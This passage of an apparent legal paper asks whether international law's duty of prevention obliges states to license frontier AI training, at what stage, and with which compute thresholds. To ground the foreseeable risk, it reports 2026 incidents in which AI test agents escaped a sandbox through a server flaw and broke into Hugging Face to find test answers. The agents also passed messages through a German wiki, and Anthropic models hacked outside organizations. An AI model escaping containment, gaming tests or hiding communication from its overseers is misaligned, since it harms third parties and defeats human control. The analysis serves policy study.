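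The first inference has a different weakness. A rule does not become custom merely because several treaties contain it. The International Law Commission's *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* (2018) offer guidance on how to establish that a customary rule exists. Practice alone is not enough. A government that licenses reactors because it has signed a treaty, or because its own citizens live near them, has not shown that it thinks custom requires licensing.

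The best evidence for the first inference would therefore come from states outside the treaties. If those states license reactors anyway, and other governments protest and cite the duty of prevention when one of them does not, that would be strong evidence of a general rule. National law already gives some support. The International Law Commission found that many countries require an impact assessment before authorizing hazardous industrial projects, which presupposes that such projects need authorization. But these laws do not show whether the governments believed international law required them to insist on permission.

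It would help more if a court found that a state lacked diligence because it let a dangerous activity begin without permission, even though the state had other controls. The UN General Assembly's 2022 resolution asks the Secretary-General to compile decisions that refer to the articles and invites governments to comment on their practice. The compilation and comments are the obvious place to look for such a ruling, or for governments that treat Article 6 as law.

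A disagreement between two judges about impact assessments suggests how a court might reach that conclusion. The European Society of International Law's essay on procedure and substance describes their opinions in the joined cases between Costa Rica and Nicaragua. Judge Donoghue questioned whether assessment was an independent customary duty and treated it as part of due diligence. Judge Dugard thought that custom required it separately. Otherwise, he feared, a state whose project had turned out to be harmless could argue that it had never owed any diligence when planning it. Supporters of the first inference can follow Donoghue and show that a careful government would insist on a licence for an activity that dangerous, without having to find a customary rule about licences.

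Negotiating records could support the second inference if they showed that states regarded licensing as a new obligation, as could examples of states that control equally dangerous activities without permits and meet no protest. Expert statements of the general duty that omit permission also support it. A recent example is the Institute of International Law's *Harm Prevention Rules Applicable to the Environment of Areas Beyond National Jurisdiction* (2025), which covers harm to the high seas, the deep seabed and the atmosphere outside national airspace. Jutta Brunnée, who wrote the ESIL essay, was one of its two rapporteurs. The resolution repeats the Pulp Mills formula almost word for word. It obliges states to make sure that someone assesses the risk before they undertake or permit an activity that may cause such harm. It also has rules on notification and consultation, but none requiring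 permission for the activity.

That omission is not conclusive, because the resolution covers every activity that may seriously affect the oceans or the atmosphere, and a permit requirement that made sense for a reactor might be excessive for many of them. Article 6 of the 2001 articles, by contrast, would require permission for everything within their scope, even an ordinary paper mill on a border river, and the evidence that custom contains so broad a rule is weak. The first inference is narrower because it concerns only activities that could cause a disaster, for which the Commission expects a much higher standard of care.

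## Deciding whether the duty requires a licence to train frontier AI

No treaty obliges states to license AI training, so anyone who thinks the duty of prevention requires it has to argue from due diligence. The argument needs four premises:

1. Training a frontier model carries a foreseeable risk of significant harm in other states.
2. The duty of prevention covers harm that spreads through software.
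3. A careful state controls activities this dangerous before they begin.
4. Only a licence gives a state that control.

Under premises 1 to 3 alone, a state would have to control frontier training in advance but could choose the method, a choice that premise 4 removes.

### A foreseeable risk of harm abroad

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) explained in its 21 July disclosure that it had been measuring how well the models could exploit software weaknesses. For the test, it had made them less likely to refuse such work and had left out the filters it uses in its products. The test environment had no direct internet access, only a connection to an internal server that supplied software packages. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that server, used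 it to reach the internet, and searched Hugging Face for the test answers.

The behaviour had begun in training, where an agent left a note for other agents on the package server on 12 May, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Two weeks later an agent reached the internet. An internal team noticed some of this in late May. But the managers who handled a security incident on the same server in early July did not realise that agents were using it to communicate, and the tests resumed. By 11 July agents were running commands on Hugging Face's computers. OpenAI's security monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face announced the break-in. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

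The damage seems to have been modest. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorized access to some internal datasets and credentials, but no sign of tampering with the models the company offers to the public.

Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, had the same problem. Chan (2026), in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, reported that the company found its three cases after reviewing more than 141,000 test runs. That rate is low, but a developer that runs tests on this scale should still expect a few break-ins.

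In September Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, cited such incidents when they pressed for a vote on their bill for a federal programme to assess AI systems. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) quotes their letter, which refers to "rogue AI agent swarms" breaking into public websites and systems. A few days earlier Blumenthal (2026) had written to OpenAI about an abandoned German website, where researchers had found nearly 20,000 posts by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The agents had used the site to communicate for weeks. Reuters' *OpenAI agents hijacked German website*, which drew on the researchers' report, gives a lower figure, more than 15,000 edits, and identifies the site as DseWiki, a wiki for programmers. OpenAI told Reuters that this activity had nothing to do with Hugging Face.

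The evidence for other sites is weaker. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that volunteers had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, but nobody had independently confirmed much of it or linked most of the newly found sites to a company. At that point OpenAI had acknowledged only the German wiki.

The wiki incident is legally interesting because an American company's agents interfered with a website in Germany. But filling a neglected wiki with messages did Germany only trivial harm, and OpenAI's accounts of the Hugging Face break-in don't describe significant damage outside the United States. So neither incident shows that a state has already suffered the kind of harm the duty is meant to prevent.

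They make such harm foreseeable. Agents that can take over a technology company's servers could probably do the same to a foreign hospital or port, which may have weaker security. The International Court of Justice expects a careful state to heed plausible indications of a risk, and the United States has had stronger evidence than that since July 2026. OpenAI had little reason to exaggerate how badly it lost control of its own product, yet it called the incident a "warning shot" and wrote that agents could now "take dangerous actions that no human directed".

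It is harder to say what the United States should have known before July. Some OpenAI staff had seen warning signs in May, but the company did not disclose its role until 21 July. A government can reasonably say it did not know what was in one company's internal logs. That excuse is weaker if the government never set up a way to find out, because the International Law Commission expects states to keep looking for dangerous activities on their territory.

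The incidents provide much less evidence about autonomous replication. Neither of OpenAI's reports describes a model copying its weights to another computer. The agents used outside machines, including one outside account as a relay and another for storage, but OpenAI could respond by stopping its test runs and deactivating the research model. That would not have been enough if copies had been running elsewhere. To replicate, a model would have to move a very large file out of the company, find enough suitable chips, and stay hidden from the chips' owners. The July agents did complete some of the steps towards this, such as leaving the test environment and obtaining other people's passwords.

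The public record may also be incomplete. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate the agents' behaviour, but only between 7 and 13 July.

Premise 1 is therefore sound for break-ins. For replication, it depends on the Commission's other category of risk, a low probability of disastrous harm. The premise also needs a small correction, because a model that is only learning to predict text cannot break into anything. The danger arises when developers give a model tools and let it act, which they now do during later training as well as in tests.

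### Harm that spreads through software

The Commission's 2001 articles apply only where an activity does harm through its "physical consequences". A data centre has physical effects, since it draws power, gives off heat and might catch fire, but nobody proposes to license AI training because of the fire risk. When an AI agent in California breaks into a server in Frankfurt, a signal crosses the border, and the damage depends on what the signal makes the server do.

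One reply is that the damage can still be physical, since patients might die if an agent shut down a hospital's computers. A strict reader of the articles could answer that a rise in interest rates may ruin lives abroad too, and the Commission deliberately excluded monetary policy. But interest rates affect people through the decisions of many others, such as lenders and employers, whereas the agent's signal operates the hospital's machines directly. That seems a good enough reason to treat them differently. The Commission's example of the weapons depot also helps, because the articles cover an accidental explosion there but not a soldier taking the weapons to war. An escaped model is a little like the explosion, while a criminal who uses a released model to attack a hospital is more like the soldier.

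This reply stretches the articles to cover some escapes, but not losses of data, money or secrets, which are the more likely results of a break-in.

The physical limit comes from the articles, not customary law, but the Court's environmental rulings don't show that the customary duty is any wider. Lawyers who want a wider duty have therefore looked to other rules.

Coco and Dias begin with the Corfu Channel rule, which they treat as separate from the no-harm rule. As they read it, a state that knows or should know that acts contrary to other states' rights are coming from its territory must take all necessary steps against them, even if private actors are responsible. They apply the rule to AI-driven disinformation about elections, which has no physical consequences. They also argue that international obligations generally apply whatever technology is used, so new technology does not require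 new rules.

The Corfu Channel rule may not cover a break-in by an AI agent. It applies only to acts contrary to another state's rights, and it is not obvious that vandalizing a private wiki violates any of Germany's rights. States also disagree about whether the rule binds them online. Coco and Dias cite Finland, France and the Netherlands, which have described due diligence in the use of information technology as both a principle and an obligation. New Zealand said in 2020 that it was not yet convinced that such an obligation existed specifically for cyberspace, and the United Kingdom took a similar position in 2021. Both were referring to a set of norms that UN members had expressly agreed were voluntary.

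Coco and Dias's chapter also dates from July 2021, when nearly all AI systems performed narrow tasks. It is mostly about biased data, autonomous weapons and social media. It proposes measures for states, including impact assessments, testing, continued oversight, human involvement and regulation. A law could include all of these measures with or without a licensing requirement.

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* bases the duty on the right to life and adds the precautionary principle, under which a state should not postpone preventive measures for lack of scientific certainty if delay might have irreversible results. The article acknowledges that scientists disagree about how likely AI is to cause human extinction, but argues that the general agreement that the risk is above zero is enough because the harm would be so great. Since it regards precaution as a general principle of international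 law, it concludes that states already have a duty to regulate to protect life from this danger.

An advantage of the argument is that nobody needs to show physical consequences or environmental damage. But any risk above zero is a very low threshold. Some virus research would meet it, and an unusual physics experiment might too, so the argument needs a plausible account of how the harm would occur. The incidents of 2026 provide part of that account. The legal status of precaution is also less secure than the article suggests. In Pulp Mills, the Court said only that a precautionary approach might be relevant to interpreting the river treaty, and it refused to let precaution shift the burden of proof.

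The right to life is also difficult to rely on because the main treaty protecting it, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, is hard to apply to the two countries with the leading developers. China has signed the covenant but never ratified it, and the United States, which has ratified it, has long maintained that it protects only people within American territory. The committee that monitors the covenant disagrees, and has said that states owe a duty to people abroad whose lives their activities affect directly and foreseeably. A lawyer could also rely on the right to life in customary law, but would still have to show that it protects people in other countries from a private company.

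Premise 2 is therefore plausible for escapes that cause physical damage and contested for the rest. Article 6 of the 2001 articles is the only general text under which states must require permission in advance, and it applies only to activities within the articles. Opponents of the articles' physical limit may overlook that a lawyer who avoids it by relying on Corfu Channel or the right to life can no longer use Article 6. That lawyer is left with a duty to take suitable measures, and must argue for a licence entirely from premises 3 and 4.

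### Control before the activity begins

A government can leave many software failures to the courts. If a faulty program wipes a firm's records, the firm can restore them from a backup and recover the cost from the developer. Control in advance matters when nobody can restore what was lost, so the possibility of replication is more important to the argument than past incidents.

A developer can be slow to notice what is happening. In the July incident, OpenAI's alarm came 68 days after the first note on the package server. If one of the agents involved had been able to copy itself, a regulator who waited for evidence of harm would probably have acted too late.

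The best objection to requiring a licence is that officials would have little to examine before training. Engineers can estimate what a mill will discharge from its design, but they cannot predict a model's abilities from its training plan. Developers are often surprised by what their own models can do. An assessment made before the run might be mostly guesswork, and a state that required one would delay training for little gain in safety.

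But officials could examine the precautions even if they could not examine the model. OpenAI found afterwards that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have caught the agents more than a day before they breached Hugging Face. OpenAI already monitored much of its other work this way, but not these tests. It also found that the instructions and software around the model in ChatGPT could make it over a hundred times less likely to attack infrastructure. An inspector with an ordinary checklist could have asked in June why the tests had neither protection. The inspector could not have found the unknown flaw in the package server, so an inspection would have reduced the risk of a breach without eliminating it, which is all that due diligence requires.

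OpenAI's conduct since July is further evidence of what reasonable care involves. It paused part of the training of its latest models while it strengthened its security. In August it was still holding back its largest planned run of this kind until smaller runs had produced more evidence about the model's behaviour and its own safeguards. If one developer thinks it sensible to gather evidence before a large run, a government can hardly call it excessive to require this of every developer. At present, OpenAI alone decides when it has enough evidence, and its competitors don't have to gather any.

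Premise 3 is therefore fairly strong for the most capable models, at least once they have tools to act with. It gets weaker as models get smaller or better understood. If a state required advance control over every student's training run, its inspectors would spend time on harmless work.

### Whether only a licence will do

A state needs more than liability to meet its duty to prevent harm. If the United States had relied on liability alone in the summer of 2026, Hugging Face could have sued OpenAI, and the prospect of a lawsuit might have made OpenAI more careful. But the owner of a website cannot sue if nobody can tell whose agents defaced it, and Axios reported that this was true of most of the newly discovered sites. No company could pay for a disaster on the scale that worries supporters of licensing. Liability alone also does not satisfy the Pulp Mills formula, which requires administrative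 control.

A mandatory audit would have given the state more information. In August METR and Redwood Research published 91 pages on the July incident, but OpenAI had set the dates they were to cover. Blumenthal complains about those limits in his letter and calls for "vigorous, mandatory independent auditing". An auditor with a legal right to all the records would have had a better chance of finding the German wiki, which OpenAI considered a separate matter. But somebody with authority must still act on any danger an auditor finds, so audits work well only as part of another system.

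The serious alternative to a licence is a law that requires developers to notify officials before training and lets officials stop it. Under such a law, OpenAI would have had to announce the training run some months in advance and describe its safeguards. Officials could have forbidden the run, or allowed it and asked for better monitoring. The law could also have required a report in May, when staff first saw agents reaching the internet, and officials could then have halted the run. The Washington Examiner's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model* describes a bill in the US Congress with some of these features, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order developers to shut down dangerous models and report incidents.

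Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* raises the difficulty that a clever model might copy itself to avoid being shut down. This is a real objection to stopping a model late, but a power to forbid the training run beforehand meets it as well as a licence does. Once copies were out, a licence would not help much more than that power, since revoking it would not remove copies from other people's computers.

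Unlike a notification law, a licence requirement makes the developer wait when officials are slow. It also shifts the disadvantage to the developer when officials know too little. If the developer's account of its safeguards is vague, a licensing office can refuse the licence. Under a notification law, officials may have to find a reason to intervene, and the developer holds most of the evidence.

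These are good reasons for a legislature to prefer a licence. They don't make it the only adequate control, because a well-drafted notification law can provide most of the same advantages. It could start the notice period only once the developer has supplied all the required information, and let officials extend the period when they need more time. With enough of these provisions, a notification law becomes hard to tell apart from a licensing law in practice, and it would be odd if international law accepted only one of them.

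So premise 4 is false as a general claim, though a narrower version might be true. The care a state owes depends partly on its means, and a rich state that hosts several frontier developers cannot rely on a notice system if its officials never read the notices. It would have to hire more officials or make the developers wait. If it refused to hire them, a licence could be the only adequate control left. But an office that has too few officials to read notices would probably judge applications badly too.

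Even though premise 4 fails, a state must still take substantial steps. *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from the Office of Senator Mark Warner, describes the American government's pre-release review of frontier models under Executive Order 14409 as voluntary. A voluntary review gives officials no control over a developer that declines to take part. If premises 1 to 3 are right, the federal government would have to identify another control that binds developers before the dangerous activity begins.

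### What China and the European Union require

China comes closer than the European Union to requiring permission. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since 2023, apply to companies that offer generative AI services to the public in China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilize people, the company must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. In practice, companies wait for the filing to go through before they launch, so filing works much like a licence to release. But the measures exempt companies that develop AI without offering it to the Chinese public, so a developer can train a model and use it internally without filing anything under them.

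The European Union's AI Act does not require a licence for general-purpose models. It presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will be reached. The developer must also test the model, reduce the risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can examine the model, impose fines and require the developer to restrict or withdraw it. This is close to notification with a power to stop, except that the developer may begin training before it gives notice and the duties cover only models for the European market.

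If the duty of prevention required a licence to train, China and the EU's members with frontier developers would be in breach, along with the United States. A customary rule is hard to establish when all the states most affected by it ignore it. Chinese practice also offers little support for a duty to license release. The Chinese rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and the assessments mostly cover what a chatbot may say to people in China, so they aren't evidence that China thinks it owes other countries a licensing system.

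However, common practice does not settle what reasonable care is. In the T. J. Hooper, an American case of 1932, a court held the owners of two tugboats liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast, even though hardly any tug owners supplied radios at the time. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a whole industry could be slow to adopt an obvious precaution. Governments could be slow in the same way, and the standard of due diligence rises as they learn more about a risk. But the tug owners had no other way of hearing the forecast at sea, whereas a state without a licensing law may have other ways of controlling a training run.

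### Who could settle the question

A treaty would give the clearest answer. States could copy the Convention on Nuclear Safety and oblige one another to license frontier training, which would make the argument from due diligence unnecessary. But a treaty binds only the states that join it, and this one would achieve little without the United States. Solender reports that in September 2026 President Trump dismissed the idea of AI taking over the world as a "hoax". A smaller group of states could still conclude a treaty. Its main legal effect on other states would be as evidence of what careful governments do, and that evidence would be as ambiguous as the evidence from existing licensing treaties.

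An advisory opinion from the International Court of Justice would not need American consent. The UN General Assembly can vote to ask the Court any legal question, as it did on climate change in March 2023. The Court answered more than two years later, in July 2025, which is a long time in AI development. UN specialized agencies may ask only about matters within their own field. For that reason, the Court refused in 1996 to answer the World Health Organization's question about the legality of nuclear weapons, although it answered a similar question from the General Assembly. The Assembly would therefore be the safest body to request an opinion on AI.

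Much of the Court's answer would depend on how the Assembly worded the question. If it asked what obligations states have in relation to dangerous AI, the Court could repeat the Pulp Mills formula and never mention licences. To be sure of an answer on licences, the Assembly would have to ask specifically whether states must require permission for training. Even then, the Court would have no equivalent of the UN's climate panel to rely on for facts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* comes closest, but it records considerable disagreement among its experts.

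The remaining route is a dispute between two states, and jurisdiction is the first obstacle. The United States withdrew its general acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction in the 1980s, during a case Nicaragua had brought against it, and China does not accept it either. A state injured by an escaped model would need a treaty that gives the Court jurisdiction over the dispute, or an agreement to arbitrate like the one behind the Trail Smelter case. It would also have to prove where the model came from and what the host government had failed to do.

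Even a judgment might not settle whether the duty requires a licence. The most likely defendant is a state with weak controls or none, and a court could find that such a state had failed in due diligence without saying which controls would have been enough. The court would reach the question of licences only if the state had notice of the training run and the power to stop it, used both with care, and let the run go ahead without a licence.

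## Choosing the stage at which permission is needed

A government that decides to control frontier models in advance must also choose whether developers need permission before training a model, before using it internally, or before releasing it to the public. A law that instead requires developers to give notice and lets officials stop them involves the same choice, because officials need a deadline for objecting. Requiring permission earlier can prevent more kinds of accident, but it gives officials less to examine.

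| Permission needed before | What officials can examine | Replication they can still prevent | What delay costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The planned computation, data and safeguards, and tests of earlier or smaller models | Any copying by the new model, which does not exist yet | Idle chips, unless the developer has other work for them |
| Internal deployment | The trained model and its test results | Copying while the developer's staff use the model, but not during training or earlier tests | The developer has paid for a model that its staff cannot use |
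| Release | All of the above, and records of internal use | Copying that starts with customers or with people who download the weights | Lost sales, and a longer wait for whatever good the model does |

### What each licence can prevent

A licence to release a model does not cover one that copies itself during testing or internal use, because the developer needs no permission for either. For example, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to a few partners on 26 June 2026 at the US government's request, and on 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. By 11 July, agents in OpenAI's internal tests were running commands on Hugging Face's computers. OpenAI needed no permission for these tests, which involved GPT-5.6 Sol and its unreleased successor, according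 to *When the sandbox isn’t safe* (2026).

The same article describes an earlier warning at Anthropic, in April, when the company's head of model safety, Sam Bowman, received an email from its Mythos model saying that the model was on the internet. Mythos was still being tested. Nobody has reported that any of these models copied itself, but if one had done so, a release licence would not yet have applied.

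A release licence is still worth having for open weights, because anyone who downloads them can remove the safeguards and tell the model to spread.

A licence for internal deployment would only partly close the gap. OpenAI's agents left their first note on a package server in May, during training, so a licence required only after training would have come too late. A licence would work better if required when a developer first gives a model tools and lets it act, because that is when the danger begins. Officials could then test the model before the later training in which agents practise on real software.

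That moment would be hard to define in law. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) compares licensing frontier AI with approving new medicines, and lists the difficulty of defining the regulated product as one place where the comparison fits badly. A pill on sale contains the same drug that the company tested, whereas developers keep changing a model throughout its life. The International Law Commission's 2001 articles suggest one solution, which is to require fresh permission for any change that may increase the risk or alter its nature.

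A licence to train avoids this problem because the run has a planned start. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience sees it as an advantage that such licences let government examine high-risk models before release. Officials cannot test a model before it is trained, but they can compare the proposed run with the last one. Anderljung and colleagues suggest that developers avoid large jumps in capability between generations. If a company wanted to use fifty times as much computation as before, an official could reasonably ask for an intermediate model first. AI:FAR's *Frontier AI Regulation Blueprint* similarly combines permission for high-risk models with testing a small version before building larger ones. Comparisons with smaller models are of limited help, because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly as models grow.

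### How long a run takes and how long a review can take

A common rule of thumb estimates training computation as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are words or parts of words. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how the parameters should change. A model with one trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens therefore needs:

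6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 operations

Suppose the developer has 100,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations a second. That speed is about 40 per cent of the rated speed of Nvidia's H100, which a commenter on *On the Gladstone Report* gives as 989 trillion operations a second. Together the chips would perform 4 × 10^19 operations a second and finish in three million seconds, or about 35 days. Newer chips would take less time.

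A ninety-day review would last more than twice as long as this training run. The River Uruguay treaty gave Argentina 180 days to respond, and the 2001 articles allow notified states six months. Both periods are five times as long as the run. They suited pulp mills, which take years to build and then run for decades. The twelve days between GPT-5.6's limited launch and its clearance are closer to the industry's pace, but that review concerned a finished model.

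The cost of waiting depends on whether the chips sit idle. At two dollars per chip-hour, the rate DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used in its published accounts, 100,000 chips cost $4.8 million a day. The whole run would cost about $170 million, and ninety idle days would cost more than $430 million. A sensible developer would apply while still preparing the data and use the chips for something else in the meantime. Unexpected delays would be the expensive ones, so officials could reduce the cost considerably by setting a firm deadline and asking for all the information they need at the start.

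The cost of developing a model is another reason to require permission early. Once a company has spent $170 million on a model, it will press hard for approval, and officials may find it difficult to refuse.

Staffing matters at least as much as the deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) observes that a requirement to test models before release constrains developers only to the extent that the testing agency can keep up with new models. It adds that, with only about five frontier developers, government testers could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. A training licence would also require staff, but reviewing a training plan takes less equipment than testing a model.

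### What should trigger the requirement

A law could apply to training runs above a certain amount of computation, to companies above a certain size, or to models with certain abilities. Only the first two criteria can be applied before training, because nobody can measure a model's abilities until it exists.

A company can easily state in advance how much computation a training run will use, and officials can check that figure against the chips the company owns or rents. But the rule has to count planned computation. The 100,000 chips above would pass the European Union's threshold of 10^25 operations in less than three days, which is too little time for officials to respond if they hear about the run only when it passes the threshold.

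Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, found that proposals for international agreements set their first threshold anywhere from 10^21 to 10^25 operations. The lowest threshold would cover models that used about a hundred-thousandth of the computation in the example, and would therefore cover a great deal of ordinary research.

Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues for a trigger based on the developer instead of the model. This would cover everything a large company builds, including small models with surprising abilities. But a newcomer with a small budget could build something dangerous before it was large enough to be covered. LawAI, a legal research institute, prefers compute thresholds for now, combined with other measures, and thinks that updating the thresholds may be the most important part of any AI policy.

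Two American blueprints from 2026 combine a compute threshold with a financial one. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, covers developers that have started a training run of at least 10^26 operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Anthropic (2026) proposes a threshold of 10^25 operations plus either $500 million in yearly AI revenue or $1 billion in yearly research spending, which would cover Anthropic itself. Because a developer must meet both conditions, each blueprint leaves out small companies with enormous runs and large companies with only small ones. Small companies rarely do enormous runs because they are expensive, but large companies with only small runs will become more common as training gets more efficient.

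The main concern is what a model can do. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* records that in 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked Congress for an agency to license AI efforts "above a certain scale of capabilities". ARI and Anthropic both expect that regulators may eventually define covered models by capability. However, tests of capability are still unreliable. Scholefield and colleagues note that rewording a prompt can change the result significantly, and that the UK's AI Security Institute has said its tests cannot certify a system as safe.

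A capability trigger could still work for training if it were based on the developer's previous model. If that model could break out of a test environment, the developer would need permission to train a stronger one, however little computation it planned to use.

### How capability gets under a fixed threshold

DeepSeek's models show how poorly a fixed compute threshold can track capability. Its V3 model uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the rule of thumb gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the European threshold. DeepSeek then trained V3 further to reason through problems and released the result, R1, in January 2025. R1 roughly matched OpenAI's best released model at mathematics and programming, and DeepSeek later put the cost of the extra training at $294,000. *Beyond the Threshold* uses R1 to argue that moving a threshold cannot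 solve this problem, because better design keeps reducing the computation a given ability requires.

Distillation, in which one model learns from another's answers, widens the gap. DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter model made by Alibaba on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by R1. The resulting model beat OpenAI's o1-mini on most of the tests DeepSeek reported. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens, each pass over them took less than 10^21 operations, below even the lowest threshold in the treaty proposals. By 2026 distillation worried the leading developers enough that Anthropic proposed official channels for reporting attempts to copy models this way.

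The rate of improvement is uncertain. Longterm Wiki's *Compute Thresholds*, updated in January 2026, estimates that efficiency doubles every 8 to 17 months. At those rates, a model that needs 10^26 operations today would need only 10^25 in two to five years. A legal limit could speed this up because, as one commenter on *On the Gladstone Report* points out, developers who face a limit on computation have a strong reason to find methods that use less.

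A law can close some of these gaps by counting more of the computation. Experts disagree about whether to include later training and the computation a model uses when it answers questions. Keep the Future Human's *Compute accounting technical details* proposes counting every computation that could have affected the model's output, including the preparation of its data. Under that method, a distilled model's total would include the computation of the model it was distilled from. The method is logical but hard to apply when the original model belongs to another company, which may not know its model has been copied and may not disclose how the model was trained.

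Revising the threshold regularly is simpler. Scholefield and colleagues cite suggestions ranging from a yearly meeting of governments to a review every couple of months. But a regulator that keeps lowering the threshold will cover more and more developers, many of them harmless. That is a good reason to keep a high compute threshold for training licences, since nothing else can be measured at that stage, and to rely on company size and tested capability for internal deployment and release.

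### Proposals to license training

*Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024) is the best-known national plan. The consultancy Gladstone AI produced it for the US State Department, but it did not represent the government's views. It proposed an agency with power to license both the development and the deployment of advanced AI. The agency would set its thresholds by working backwards from a "breakout" time, the time someone would need to train a model equal to the best available. The plan's example was 18 months for a model equal to GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time.

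The chip limit implied by a breakout time is easy to calculate. If GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, as outsiders have estimated, training it over 18 months would need about 1,000 of the chips in the earlier example. A government that wanted 18 months' warning would have to supervise any larger group of chips. If training became four times as efficient, the limit would fall to about 250 chips. Readers took the plan's numerical thresholds as recommendations, but the Gladstone team replied in a comment on *On the Gladstone Report* that the numbers were only examples, since any fixed number might soon be out of date.

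ControlAI, a campaign group, included licences in *A Narrow Path* (2024), its plan to prevent AI that surpasses humans. A later brief, *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, developed these into a licensing system for the United States. A developer would need a training licence for any run above 10^25 operations and would have to submit plans for reducing risks and shutting the system down. Data centres capable of more than 10^17 operations a second would need a compute licence, and companies building products on a licensed model would need an application licence. The training and compute limits work well together, because a data centre just below the compute limit would need more than three years to reach the training limit. ControlAI has also written a version for any country to adopt.

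The brief would also ban unauthorized replication and forbid AI systems to improve other AI systems, whatever their size. The ban on replication is a useful condition for a licence, but the ban on AI improving AI would now stop much of the work at the leading companies. ARI also treats automated AI research as a danger, but would regulate it instead of banning it. Developers would have to test for the risk, meet federal standards for managing it, and report to the government every quarter and soon after any major change.

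The design that fits the duty of prevention most closely is the oldest of the four. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, proposed an international organization that would certify states instead of companies. To be certified, a state would have to adopt the organization's standards in its own law and show that it could enforce them, which closely resembles the two halves of the Pulp Mills formula. One version of the standards would require licences for three things:

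- models trained with more than, for example, 10^24 operations
- the companies that train large models
- data centres with more than about 1,000 suitable chips

Before creating a model, developers would describe it, its data and its hardware to their national regulator. Data centres could not serve unlicensed companies or projects.

States in the scheme would refuse imports of products containing AI from uncertified countries and could stop selling them chips. Trager and colleagues borrowed the idea from aviation, where the United States can bar the airlines of a country that fails to meet international safety standards. A small state that could not afford its own inspectors could ask the organization to monitor its companies. The structure is less dated than the example threshold, which the 100,000 chips would now reach in seven hours. The scheme's greater weakness is that trade pressure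 works badly on the United States and China, which have the largest AI industries.

Scholefield and colleagues recommend a treaty that controls training without requiring permission to start. Above a threshold set by national AI safety institutes, public bodies would test models at agreed intervals during development. If they found an unacceptable risk, the state would have to make the developer pause. This avoids delay at the start and lets officials test the model itself. But the first test must come before the model can act, and even a two-week interval allows only two tests before the end of a 35-day run.

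More recent US blueprints put less weight on permission before training. Anthropic's would let an agency restrict deployment, while ARI's would let the government temporarily halt development in an emergency. ARI's also defines deployment to include internal use, which corrects the main fault of a licence that applies only at release, namely that it does not cover models used inside the company.

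### The objection that licensing would not work

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argued against licences in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, published in AI as Normal Technology in June 2023. They argued that malicious developers would ignore a licensing requirement, and that governments could catch them only by monitoring data centres ever more closely as training became cheaper. They noted that the cost of training an image classifier to a given standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, and estimated that Falcon, then one of the most capable open language models, cost less than $1 million to train on 384 chips over two months. They concluded that a licensing system would at most "buy a few years of time".

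They were right about costs, as DeepSeek showed. But Falcon was never close to the frontier in computation. Training its largest version at the time, which had 40 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens took about 2.4 × 10^23 operations, one five-hundredth of the run in the example. Old abilities have become cheaper while the largest runs have grown, and ARI reports that only the largest reach 10^26 operations today. A licence for those runs would concern a handful of well-known companies, so officials could enforce it without watching every small data centre. They might still be unable to detect a large run carried out in secret.

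The objection also assumes that the danger comes from people who would break the law. The escapes of 2026 happened at OpenAI and Anthropic, established companies that would almost certainly apply for a licence. As with chemical plants, rules prevent accidents among law-abiding operators even if criminals ignore them.

A few years of delay may be very valuable, because the first model able to replicate would face better defences if developers and governments used the time to improve monitoring and security. Due diligence does not require a permanent solution, and under the 2001 articles a state that cannot prevent harm must at least reduce the risk. However, Kapoor and Narayanan could fairly answer that a delay is useful only if somebody uses it well, and that a cheap copy of a dangerous model would eventually escape the licensing system anyway, a danger for which a training licence is a poor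 remedy.

They also complain that licences protect large companies from competition. When thousands of products depend on the same few models, they argue, one security flaw can affect them all, and licensed companies can dismiss their critics as uninformed outsiders. A more recent essay, *When AI Safety Becomes a Competitive Moat*, makes a similar argument against Anthropic's framework. It notes that the developer of GLM 5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download, charges $4.40 per million output tokens, while Anthropic charges $50 for Fable 5. If compliance costs or delays kept such models off the market, customers would pay more.

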